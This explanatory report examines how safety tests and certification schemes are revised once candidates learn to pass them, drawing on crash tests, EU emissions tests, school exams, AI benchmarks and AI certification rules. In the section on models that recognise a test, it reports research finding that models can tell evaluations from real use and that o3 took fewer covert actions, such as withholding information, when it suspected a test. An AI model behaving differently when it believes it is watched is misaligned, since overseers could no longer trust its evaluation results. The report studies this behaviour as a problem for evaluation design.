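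Choosing the better-paid task at random can lead an agent to split its effort between tasks. Suppose the agent has ten hours and will earn £2 for each hour spent on whichever task a coin toss later selects. Spending all ten hours on one task earns either £20 or nothing, while splitting them equally earns £10 for certain. An agent who dislikes risk will split the hours unless one task is much harder than the other.

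Ederer and colleagues find that this kind of uncertainty works best when the agent only slightly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk, and the principal badly needs both tasks done. It also works better when measurement errors are small or closely correlated across the tasks. Announced contracts do better if the principal already knows which task the agent prefers, if the agent hardly minds risk, or if balance between the tasks matters little. Under uncertainty, the principal always has to compensate the agent for bearing the added risk.

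Their result supports hidden scorecards only in some cases. Unlike linear pay, a scorecard that sets a mark for each task already requires work on both, so if a regulator can test both accurately, hiding which one counts only adds risk. Hidden tests are useful when a regulator knows how to test more items than it can actually test. They don't protect an attribute that nobody can measure, such as patients putting off seeing a doctor, because the developer knows it will never be tested.

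### What unpredictability costs

Random testing can give different results to developers who have done equally well. If two developers have each fixed nine of the ten hazards in their chatbots, there is a 32% chance that exactly one chatbot passes. Random testing also certifies some poor systems. A chatbot with only five hazards fixed has a 22% chance of passing, and if its developer can apply five times, with a new draw each time, the chance of passing at least once is 72%. Limits on reapplication therefore matter here as well.

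Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, considers secrecy, randomisation and late specification, in which the evaluator chooses all or part of the metric after people have acted. He expects secrecy to weaken as people see who gets rewarded and infer what counted. Officials may also leak the metric, particularly if their superiors judge them by the same results. He therefore thinks secret metrics are most useful when evaluators replace them after one use, as schools do with examination papers. Even then, candidates who know the usual types of question have an unfair advantage. A large developer that has been through many certifications would have the same advantage over a new one.

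Late specification lets an evaluator ignore results that look manipulated, but it also lets the evaluator favour friends or justify a decision already made. Manheim suggests settling most of the metric in advance and leaving only some parts, such as the weights, for an independent party to choose later. Late specification also delays feedback, which weakens its effect on behaviour. And it gives the regulator more of the discretion that causes the ratchet effect, because when a developer reveals what its system can do, the regulator may use this to set a harder standard.

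Randomisation can remove the suspicion of favouritism if the regulator publishes the pool of items and the method of drawing them, then draws after developers have submitted their systems. A regulator might also vary how thoroughly it tests. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that police who want to minimise crime may do best with intense surveillance at irregular intervals. By analogy, a regulator with few staff could test some systems thoroughly instead of testing every system lightly.

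None of this works if developers don't know what the regulator wants. Manheim points out that people who don't understand the goal will find the rewards arbitrary and make no effort to earn them. A regulator can hide the questions, but it has to publish what it expects a safe medical chatbot to do, in enough detail for a developer to decide which repairs to make.

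## What happened when real tests were revised?

People who test cars, pupils and AI systems have often had to replace or extend a test once nearly every candidate could pass it. Some also measured the outcome they cared about, and their records show whether a neglected attribute recovered after the revision and how much of the rise in results reflected real improvement.

### Crash tests and the other front seat

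The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by US car insurers, has crash-tested new cars since 1995. It rates each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor on each test. Its safety awards require particular ratings, so a good rating works much like a pass mark.

In the original test, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a barrier with 40% of its width, on the driver's side. Most of the first cars tested were rated poor or marginal. By 2012 nearly all were rated good, but drivers of those cars were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured these drivers involved only the front corner of the car.

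In 2012 the institute therefore added a "small overlap" test, in which 25% of the car's width hits a rigid barrier. Such a crash bypasses most of the main front structure. At first only about 10% of cars earned a good rating, and 40% a poor one. Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, found that 13 carmakers had already redesigned models. Some had strengthened the occupant compartment, and others had added parts that push the car sideways off the barrier.

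But the new test struck only the driver's side. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. One would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

The 2015 Toyota RAV4 performed worst in the passenger-side test. After an earlier RAV4 earned a poor driver-side rating in 2013, Toyota improved that side enough to earn a good one. The press report *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show* noted that Toyota did not make the same improvements on the passenger side. In the passenger-side crash, the structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the car than it had on the driver's side, and the door opened.

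Inspection would not have revealed all of these differences. With the bumper covers off, only two of the seven cars looked different on the two sides. Two others looked symmetrical but did much worse on the passenger side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) explains that their makers had probably used a different material or slightly thicker metal on the driver side only.

Carmakers were giving passengers less protection than they knew how to provide, so these results establish an ideal loss. They don't show whether there was also an actual loss, because Mueller and Nolan compared the two sides of the same car and did not compare passenger protection before and after the redesigns. The institute had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side so that they could fix more models sooner.

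The engineers also ran the older 40% test on the passenger side of two of the cars, including the RAV4, and both did well. Carmakers sell many of these models worldwide, and testers in countries with right-hand-drive cars already run that test on the same side. The passenger side may have lagged in the small overlap test because only IIHS ran it, so no other organisation's scorecard covered that side.

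### How quickly the passenger side recovered

IIHS said in June 2016 that it might add a passenger-side rating, and did so in 2017. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned good ratings, one was acceptable and two were marginal. The earlier results were for small SUVs, so part of the difference may come from the choice of vehicles. Still, none of the 13 had a poor or marginal structure. The remaining problem was airbags that did not reliably protect the passenger's head. By 2023 virtually every car the institute tested earned good ratings on both sides.

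Some carmakers had evidently begun work before the test existed. In IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), Mueller noted that many of the cars had improved passenger airbags, apparently designed for the coming test and another that the US government was considering. So a developer that anticipates a revision can help the public if the easiest way to prepare is to improve the neglected attribute.

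The institute also kept the driver-side test when it added the new one. Carmakers therefore couldn't start neglecting the driver's side the way the chatbot developer neglected tested safety when the regulator replaced one test with another.

### The back seat and the dark

Another omission lasted much longer. The 1995 test had a dummy only in the driver's seat. Carmakers made the front of the occupant compartment much stronger, then added airbags and better seat belts for the people in front, but often left the back seat without them.

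Back-seat passengers had once been substantially less likely to die in such crashes than people in front. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) reports that in cars from the 2007 model year onwards, the risk of a fatal injury is 46% higher for belted passengers in the back than for belted occupants in front. This difference could have arisen without the back seat becoming more dangerous. If the risk in the back had once been 27% lower than in front and never changed, halving the risk in front would make it 46% higher.

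In 2022, IIHS added a second dummy, seated behind the driver, to a crash test it had used for 27 years. All 15 small SUVs in the first group had good ratings on the original test. On the new one, two were rated good, one acceptable, three marginal and nine poor. In a later round, four of 13 midsize SUVs were rated good, according to IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs*.

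IIHS has since required a good result on this test for all its 2026 awards. It counted 63 winners under the new rules, compared with 48 at the same point a year earlier. The awards also depend on other tests, but such an increase would be unlikely if carmakers were still ignoring the back seat.

Tests can also omit the conditions that matter most. IIHS began rating automatic braking for pedestrians in 2019, but tested only in daylight. It then found that most systems worked badly in the dark, when most fatal pedestrian crashes happen, and added a night test in 2022 (IIHS, 2025).

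According to the same history, the institute stopped testing roof strength in 2022, after the federal government had phased in a similar standard. The law therefore still prevented carmakers from building weaker roofs. The institute also retired its booster seat ratings in 2024 because most seats already earned the top rating. That is a weaker reason to drop a test, because high ratings under a test don't show what manufacturers will do without it.

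### Did better ratings make people safer?

Crash-test ratings can be checked unusually directly, by comparing them with deaths on the road. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, IIHS researchers studied frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for the car's type and weight and the driver's age and sex. Drivers of cars with a good small overlap rating were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated cars. The reduction was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% reduction was not statistically significant.

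The 12% probably understates the benefit in corner crashes, because the data covered every kind of frontal crash. The figure could also include some effects of other safety improvements carmakers made at the same time.

IIHS (2026) estimates that five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. Its researchers calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated cars had never risen. This method credits the tests with the entire rise, although carmakers might have made some of the improvements anyway. The institute is also judging its own programme. But even a much smaller figure would mean that carmakers made their cars safer as well as improving their test results.

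A good rating can also leave room for improvement. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests and real-world driver death risk* examines the measurements behind the side-impact ratings. For most of these measurements, at least 75% of the cars were within the limits for a good rating, yet the measurements still predicted drivers' risk of dying. The study suggests requiring better results. In 2021, IIHS introduced a side test with 82% more crash energy, after finding that people were still dying in more severe crashes.

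### Laboratory and road emissions

Crash ratings improved along with safety on the road. Official carbon dioxide (CO₂) figures for European cars are much less closely related to what the cars emit.

Since 2009, European Union (EU) law has limited the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured in a laboratory test. The laboratory result is a correlated proxy for emissions on the road. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) measures the gap as the percentage by which road emissions exceed the official figure. Under the old test, the New European Driving Cycle, the gap grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% for those registered in 2016.

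Regulators began replacing the cycle in 2017 with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which represents ordinary driving better. Staff at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, expected the new procedure to cut the gap roughly in half, CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported. Their colleague Peter Mock predicted that its loopholes could let the gap grow again.

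The immediate improvement was larger than that. Fuel records that drivers enter on the German website Spritmonitor show that, for cars registered in 2018, the gap was 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one. In the same records, the gap grew to about 12% for cars registered in 2023 and appears to have stopped growing in 2024.

On-board fuel meters, compulsory in new cars since 2021, show a larger gap. In data from about 8 million cars, it rose from 18% for those registered in 2021 to 19% for those registered in 2023. One likely reason for the difference from Spritmonitor's figures is that its users mostly drive private cars, while company cars tend to have larger gaps. The two series therefore shouldn't be read as a single rise from 8% to 19%.

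Most of the fall in 2018 came from correcting the official figures. A car that emits 140 grams per kilometre on the road would have an official value of about 108 if the gap were 30%, and about 130 if it were 8%. Changing the test makes the figure more accurate without making the car cleaner. Finding out whether cars became cleaner requires comparing changes in official emissions with changes in emissions on the road.

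| Cars and period | Fall in official emissions | Fall in estimated road emissions |
|---|---|---|
| All new cars, 2009–2020, old test | 26% | 12% |
| All new cars, 2018–2023, new test | 28% | 15% |
| Excluding zero-emission cars, 2018–2023, new test | 16% | 1% |

By this measure, the revision achieved much less. Under both tests, only about half of the official improvement appeared on the road. After 2018, nearly all of the real improvement came from the growing number of electric cars. Among other cars, road emissions rose by 2% between 2020 and 2023. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024) converts new test results to the old scale so that the two tests can be compared. For combustion and hybrid cars, official emissions on that scale fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, while road emissions fell by 5.8%.

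The changeover may also have given manufacturers a reason to produce poor results on the new test at first, a concern that resembles the ratchet effect. In 2020, ICCT's *On the way to “real-world” CO2 values* recommended lowering a manufacturer's future targets if it had deliberately inflated its new results relative to its old ones. If manufacturers did this, the 8% gap in 2018 was artificially small, and some of its later growth came from results returning to normal.

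### Plug-in hybrids and the missing charger

The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or an engine. Their official value depends on what share of the distance the regulator assumes people drive on the battery. Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 160 grams per kilometre otherwise. If the regulator assumes a share of 80%, the official value is 32 grams per kilometre. If the owner rarely charges the car and the true share is 25%, the car emits 120.

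Nobody measures in the laboratory how often owners charge their cars, so it is an unlisted attribute. The regulator's assumed share rises with the car's electric range. A manufacturer can therefore lower the official value by fitting a larger battery, whether or not the buyer plugs the car in.

Díaz and colleagues found that road emissions of plug-in hybrids exceeded official values by 265% for cars registered in 2021 and by 401% for those registered in 2023. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) gives newer figures in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. The average official value fell from 28 grams per kilometre for cars registered in 2023 to 24 for those registered in 2024, while average road emissions rose from 138 to 145. The official measure improved while road emissions got worse, although the cars compared were different in each year.

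Regulators changed the assumption in 2025 and plan another correction for 2027. However, newmobility.news (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. T&E says carmakers' industry group is lobbying against the 2027 change.

Díaz and colleagues want the EU to go further and lower a manufacturer's target whenever the gap between its laboratory and road emissions grows. Suppose a manufacturer has a target of 100 grams per kilometre and a gap of 15%, so its cars emit 115 on the road. If the gap grew to 20%, the target would fall to about 96, which again corresponds to 115 on the road. The manufacturer would then gain nothing by improving only its laboratory results.

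A single correction for the whole industry would be less fair, because the gaps vary widely between manufacturers. Excluding plug-in hybrids, the average gap was 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat. The remedy would also make targets depend on fuel-meter data, so regulators would have to ensure that manufacturers could not influence which cars' readings are reported.

### Volkswagen's test detection

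In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory test conditions and ran the full pollution controls only then. The gaps described above did not require a car to detect the test. The pollutants in Volkswagen's case were nitrogen oxides, not CO₂. carsales' *Test v real-world fuel consumption gap widens* mentions that the ICCT helped to uncover the fraud.

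Revising the driving cycle would have been a poor remedy, because updated software could still have easily distinguished a car on rollers in a laboratory from a car on the road. Testing on the road removes that difference. In 2017 Mock called for on-road CO₂ tests with a limit on the gap, as already existed for air pollutants. The on-board meters now provide part of this by recording what cars consume in ordinary use.

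### School tests that drop and recover

For cars, outside records of deaths or fuel use help separate real improvement from fitting the test. Education researchers separated the two another way, by bringing back the old test.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, studied a large US school district that had replaced one commercial test with another. Average third-grade mathematics results fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then returned to the old level within a few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, and the results were about half a school year lower than on the new one.

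The pupils' advantage seems to have moved from the old test to the new one. If they had learned more mathematics in general, they should have kept their old level on the old test while improving on the new one. The drop in the first year of the new test was the more informative result, and it lasted only until teachers and pupils adjusted.

*Assessments and Accountability* (Linn, 2000) describes the same saw-tooth pattern in state results, in which scores drop sharply the year a new test is introduced and rise in the years after. The pattern alone doesn't prove that every gain reflects no real learning, since an unfamiliar test can lower scores at first even if pupils know the material. Repeating the old test gives better evidence, because those pupils had several years to learn more mathematics and the gain still did not carry over.

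### AI benchmarks

AI benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare their systems. Scores on them rise much faster than crash ratings did, and the rise is harder to interpret.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Some of the problems had appeared in leading models' training data, which can raise scores without any improvement in programming. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. A score well above 84% may therefore show that a system has learned which solutions the checks accept.

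Correcting a benchmark makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 42% of which needed changes. In July 2025, the best score on its hardest tier was about 5%, on the original 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of that tier, which has 43 problems. Faulty problems can't explain most of such a large rise, but a precise comparison would require running the older systems on the corrected problems. The two official CO₂ values for the same car are difficult to compare for the same reason.

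In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation replaced the visual puzzles of its ARC-AGI-2 benchmark with interactive environments whose rules a system has to discover. People can solve all of the environments in the new benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. The best score by an AI system was 0.50% at release, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

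The initial drop resembles the one in the school district, but the old and new school tests covered similar mathematics, whereas ARC-AGI-3 tests something new. A low first score could mean that earlier gains did not generalise, that the new tasks were harder, or both. Scores may have recovered because developers built systems that learn unfamiliar rules better, or because they prepared for this type of environment. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on another with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The model was the same, so the additional 37 points came from the test conditions.

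Better evidence would come from tasks that developers had no reason to prepare for, or from results in ordinary use. Koretz and colleagues could repeat an old test because teachers had stopped preparing pupils for it. An old AI benchmark is less useful because its problems may remain in the training data of every later model.

### Models that recognise a test

AI systems can also do something like Volkswagen's test detection, without anyone having programmed them to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. People did better, at about 92%. Recognising a test when asked does not by itself show that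 a model behaves differently during tests.

Schoen and colleagues (2025) looked for that difference in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from a user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, they found that awareness of a test reduced covert actions and its absence increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model recognising the test, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4%.

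New questions won't solve this problem if they still look like test questions. An evaluator can make them more realistic, or review a random sample of real uses, as deVadoss proposes. But such a sample may contain no examples of rare and dangerous behaviour until the harm has occurred.

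## What do AI certification schemes test, and how are they revised?

A certificate for an AI system can become misleading because the system has changed or because the scorecard no longer covers what matters. Retesting can reveal changes in the system, but a system can pass every retest while neglecting something important that the scorecard omits. Certifiers therefore need rules for changing the tests as well as for repeating them, and current schemes have far more rules for repeating tests than for changing them.

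### Binding certificates, audits and labels

Certification is binding when a company needs it to put a system on the market. Levy and Perl (2026) explain in *Bounding the Black Box* that the European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company can sell a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or law enforcement. In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public submit a safety assessment when they register the service.

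An audit produces findings about a developer but does not by itself permit or forbid anything. A voluntary label shows buyers that a product has met an organisation's criteria. Other certificates cover the company instead of the product. For example, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so a certified company can still sell a poor system.

Voluntary schemes can become almost compulsory if large customers insist on them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects its customers' data. It spread because business customers began to require it from their suppliers, not because of any law.

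The same paper compares ten instruments, including the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and several labels. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, received the top rating for giving buyers a usable signal. None of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. The ratings are the judgement of a group that wants a new certificate to fill this gap, but anyone can check the finding about benefit against the instruments.

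### China's numerical pass marks

China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration set unusually explicit pass marks for generative AI in the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). At least 90% of a sample of a model's outputs must be free of all 31 listed risks, which include discrimination, leaks of personal information and forbidden political content. Providers must also sample every source of training data, before and after collecting the data, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

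The 90% mark combines all 31 risks in one rate. Suppose the test questions cover the risks equally and each question tests only one. A model could then fail every question about three risks and still pass, because those questions make up only 9.7% of the test. A separate mark for each risk would prevent this. deVadoss found the same problem with overall failure rates for different groups of users.

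The standard penalises both too few refusals and too many. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that summarises the standard, reports that a model must refuse at least 95% of 300 sampled questions that it ought to refuse, and may refuse at most 5% of 300 legitimate ones. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first test but fail the second. The second test therefore protects willingness to help, an attribute that a developer could otherwise sacrifice to look safe.

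The standard also requires the use of "technical measures" to improve accuracy and helpfulness, but the clauses that require this set no minimum. No sample of outputs can show whether a patient put off seeing a doctor, because that happens after the conversation ends.

The standard suggests that providers build a bank of risky questions, keep updating it, use it to improve the model and retest the model after every upgrade. If providers use the same questions for training and retesting, the results will overstate how safe the model is. Frequent updates make this less likely and help providers catch new ways of producing the 31 risks, but they don't add new risks to the list.

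### How the Chinese requirements changed

The 2025 standard developed from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released in February 2024. A draft of the national standard followed in May. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted standard Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* dates the adoption of the final version to 25 April 2025. It took effect on 1 November, 20 months after the release of the original document, and developers could read a draft of the new requirements for more than a year of that time.

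The draft and the final version both list 31 risks and set the same 5% limit on bad training data, but the final version has much more detail on personal information and copyright. Its English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

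Other requirements became weaker. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, the draft relaxed some of the security measures in the 2024 document, which had required providers to suspend service when a user entered illegal or harmful information three times in a row. When a revision releases developers from a requirement, the effect on the public depends on what they do with the freedom. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, and developers have reason to prefer the changes that burden them least.

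Under a clause in the 2024 document, providers should watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for AI that helps with malware or with biological and chemical weapons. The clause contains no test or pass mark. So people who write a scorecard can know about an attribute and still not test for it, perhaps because there is no agreed way to measure it.

### European requirements without numbers

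The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security, but it doesn't set numerical pass marks. Levy and Perl argue that without these, nobody can verify whether a system's risk is acceptable, and they cite legal research finding that providers largely certify themselves.

Two European standards organisations are writing harmonised standards, which are supposed to provide more precise requirements. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) explains that once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, a system that meets it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. This could make revision easier, since a committee can update a technical standard without asking legislators to amend the Act. But the first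 standards are late. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the standards were still incomplete when Autischer and colleagues wrote. The start dates for the high-risk duties have also moved, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Autischer and colleagues tried out a certification on a system that recognises emotions in faces, which an art installation uses to change the plot of a film as viewers react. Their scorecard was an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, that covers six dimensions of trustworthiness. The researchers rebuilt the system and found that its data contained too little information about race and age to test for fairness. They adapted the datasets, improved the model and assessed it again. The new version was more accurate and met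 the criteria for reliability and fairness. Testing the model also revealed faults that a review of documents could have missed.

They assessed only these two dimensions, leaving out autonomy and control, transparency, safety and security, and data protection. The researchers had rated some of these four as equally risky but ran out of time to assess them. Their trial is good evidence that a scorecard can improve what it lists when developers use it as a guide, but it doesn't show whether the improvements helped or harmed the other four dimensions. The researchers were also both developer and certifier, so the trial didn't test what happens when the two have different interests.

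Harms that no test covered may still come to light under the Act, because providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor those systems after release and report serious incidents. This works best for sudden and obvious failures. If a chatbot's reassurance leads thousands of patients to see a doctor a month late, perhaps no single case will look like an incident involving the chatbot.

### Planned changes to medical devices

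The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical devices whose software will change after approval. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the changes it expects to make, how it will validate each one and what level of performance the device must maintain. Suppose a company sells software that detects skin cancer in photographs and plans to retrain it every three months. If the plan requires the software to find at least 92% of cancers, the company can release each new version that meets this threshold, but must return to the FDA if a version falls short.

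These plans allow a device to change while the criteria stay the same, so Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* overstates what they do when it presents them as an evaluation framework that revises itself. If the criteria leave out how the software performs on a new type of camera, every planned update could meet them and still be worse for patients who use that camera. The procedure is valuable because it lets manufacturers improve and retest a product without a full application each time, but finding an omission in the criteria takes some other process.

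### Aviation standards and 34 files without an expiry date

Aviation has more experience with both kinds of rule. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes two software standards. Under DO-178C, which covers aircraft software, the most critical programs must have a complete chain from each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Code that doesn't trace back to a requirement counts against certification even if it works.

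DO-330 covers the tools that engineers use to build and check such software, and it specifies when a tool's approval stops being valid:

- If the tool, its requirements and its surroundings are all unchanged, the approval still holds.
- If only the surroundings have changed, the applicant must show that the new ones are equivalent.
- If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must analyse the effects and renew whatever parts of the approval they touch.

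The approval lapses unless the applicant makes the case for keeping it. Zietsman wants the same default for the documents that govern AI systems, and he reports that none of the 34 he examined has an expiry trigger. Five AI models rated the documents on whether they state a date, an event or any evidence that would call for a review, and all five gave every document zero.

The sample limits what this finding can show. *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (Zietsman, 2026) examined AGENTS.md files, which contain instructions for AI coding agents working on a software project. The files came from the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2026, and none is a certification scheme or a regulation. The study included only files that someone had changed in the previous six months, so people were maintaining them even though no file contained a rule requiring it. A team that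 can edit its own instructions at any time has less need of an expiry date than a regulator whose certificate the public relies on for years.

Zietsman's method also has weaknesses. He designed the scoring system himself, all the raters were AI models, and his own file scored highest in the first study, although the raters did not know it was his. The raters in that study also disagreed widely, with Gemini giving the files an average of 3.68 out of 5 and Claude giving them 2.24. This matters little for the expiry finding, because every rater agreed on it and it is easy to check by reading the files.

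The change of raters matters more for his claim that 94% of the files are inadequate, up from 37% in the first study. He attributes the increase to two new criteria and a matching threshold. But the average total on the five original criteria also fell, from 2.81 to 2.02, so the change of raters must explain some of the increase.

Zietsman also surveyed regulation in nine sectors and found no rule that requires an AI governance document to state when it stops being valid. He gives few details about his search. He argues that if aviation lacks such a rule, less rigorous sectors certainly lack it too, but this doesn't follow. He himself says that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has the most precise revalidation triggers of any instrument he examined, though they don't cover documents that govern AI.

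His most useful suggestion is that approval should lapse when an assumption fails, even if this happens before any expiry date and the system has not changed. The example is ACAS Xu, which helps drones avoid collisions. Engineers can verify that its neural network matches a table of correct manoeuvres, but the table assumes perfect sensors. If the sensors are faulty, the drone may be unsafe even when the network matches the table exactly. The medical chatbot's scorecard might assume that patients can see a doctor within a week. If waiting times grew to two months, a patient whom the chatbot wrongly reassured would lose far more time, even though the chatbot's answers had not changed.

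### The schemes compared

Revision can protect the public only if someone notices which attributes are being neglected and changes the requirements before much harm is done. The table compares the schemes on these points.

| Scheme | Pass mark | Who tests | How the requirements change | Possible evidence about unlisted attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese generative AI standard | 90% of sampled outputs free of 31 risks, plus two marks for refusals | The provider, which reports to the authorities | New edition after 20 months | The provider's own monitoring |
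| EU rules for high-risk AI | No numbers in the Act | Largely the provider | Through harmonised standards; first set incomplete | Monitoring and incident reports, once the duties apply |
| FDA change plans | Performance levels in each plan | The manufacturer | Separately from the plan | Whatever the plan requires the manufacturer to check |
| Fraunhofer catalogue, as tried by Autischer and colleagues | Criteria for two of six dimensions | The developers | No revision during the trial | None gathered |
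| Aircraft software | Full traceability; for critical functions, at most one failure in a billion hours | The developer, under US or European regulators | Editions in 1992 and 2011 | Compulsory incident reports |

How often a scorecard needs revision depends on how quickly an unlisted attribute gets worse, and none of the AI schemes has a procedure for measuring that. Test scores are only a rough guide, but they make the Chinese interval look long, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply in six months. Aviation could go 19 years between editions partly because its software behaves predictably and investigators study its failures, so a missing requirement has a good chance of being found.

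In four of the five schemes, mainly the provider's own staff see how a system behaves in use. They are well placed to notice a neglected attribute, but reporting it may lead to another pass mark that the system must meet. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe a similar problem with voluntary disclosure. A company that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, litigants and competitors, while a rival that doesn't disclose avoids that exposure.

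### Sunset clauses and reviews of the metrics

*Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* proposes that every major evaluation framework should have a sunset clause, so that it becomes invalid unless independent reviewers confirm that it still measures what it should. Between reviews, a standing body would look for four warning signs:

- Scores suddenly reach the top of the scale.
- The best systems all get nearly the same result.
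- Results improve but outcomes in real use don't.
- Test material turns up in training data.

Three of these signs show that a test has worn out, which new questions on the same subject may fix. Only a gap between test results and real outcomes is likely to reveal something the test leaves out, and that gap is the hardest sign to detect. Issues in Science and Technology cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it, and that experts haven't agreed on common terms.

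A sunset clause is meant to force the reviewers to act, but they may fail to agree in time. If the old test lapses without a replacement, developers can neglect the attribute it protected, as the medical chatbot's developer did in the worked example. The regulator could avoid this gap by keeping the old test in force until a new one is ready, but any developer who does well on the old test would then have a reason to prolong the disagreement.

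The proposal also favours rules about procedure over fixed targets. Engineers, independent researchers and affected users would meet regularly to ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure. Such a group could raise an attribute missing from the scorecard long before anyone had a metric for it. But developers would have no fixed criteria to design for, and two groups might judge the same product differently.

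### Statistical certificates with recertification

Levy and Perl, by contrast, make the requirement as exact as possible. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies. A tester then estimates the system's failure rate in those conditions, without needing access to its internal workings. The certificate is valid only if the estimate's upper limit is below the acceptable rate. The developer needs a new certificate after any material update or change of use.

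Their example is a car's automatic braking system. The tester takes images of pedestrians that the system recognises and creates many variations of each, with glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise. For each variation, the tester records the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rated most likely. If these values follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, the tester can calculate how likely the system is to choose a wrong answer. The tester then averages this probability over many images to get the failure rate, and uses a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for chance.

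Anyone can repeat such a test, so a false certificate is easy to expose. The authority also has to state publicly how much risk it accepts, which Levy and Perl compare to setting a speed limit.

The number of images needed rises steeply as the limit on the failure rate gets lower. Even if the estimated failure rate is zero, Hoeffding's inequality requires about ln(1/α) ÷ (2δ²) images to show that the true rate is at most δ, where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With α at 1%, a limit of 1% takes about 23,000 images. Levy and Perl use aviation's limit of one in a billion, which takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A simpler method, running independent trials and finding no failures, would still take 4.6 billion trials. The estimates also aren't precise enough for aviation's limit. In one check on a language model, the method was off by 0.17 percentage points, which Levy and Perl reasonably call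 accurate, but this is 1.7 million times one in a billion. The approach is therefore much more practical for limits near 1% than for aviation's limit.

The method can also fail when the confidence values do not follow a normal distribution, as often happens with typing errors in text. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the conditions until the values do. The certificate then covers only those narrower conditions, which may exclude typing errors that users make.

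Recertification uses the same failure rate and conditions as before, so it can detect that an update has made the braking system worse at recognising pedestrians, but not that the authority forgot to include cyclists. Levy and Perl acknowledge that if the conditions were badly chosen, systems would comply with a flawed metric.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* adds an expiry date to each certificate and lets the certifier suspend it after a serious incident, drift in the model's behaviour or a change in the law. Suspension protects the public sooner than waiting for the next scheduled test. But a hospital that relies on the system needs another way to do the work, because it may lose the system at short notice.

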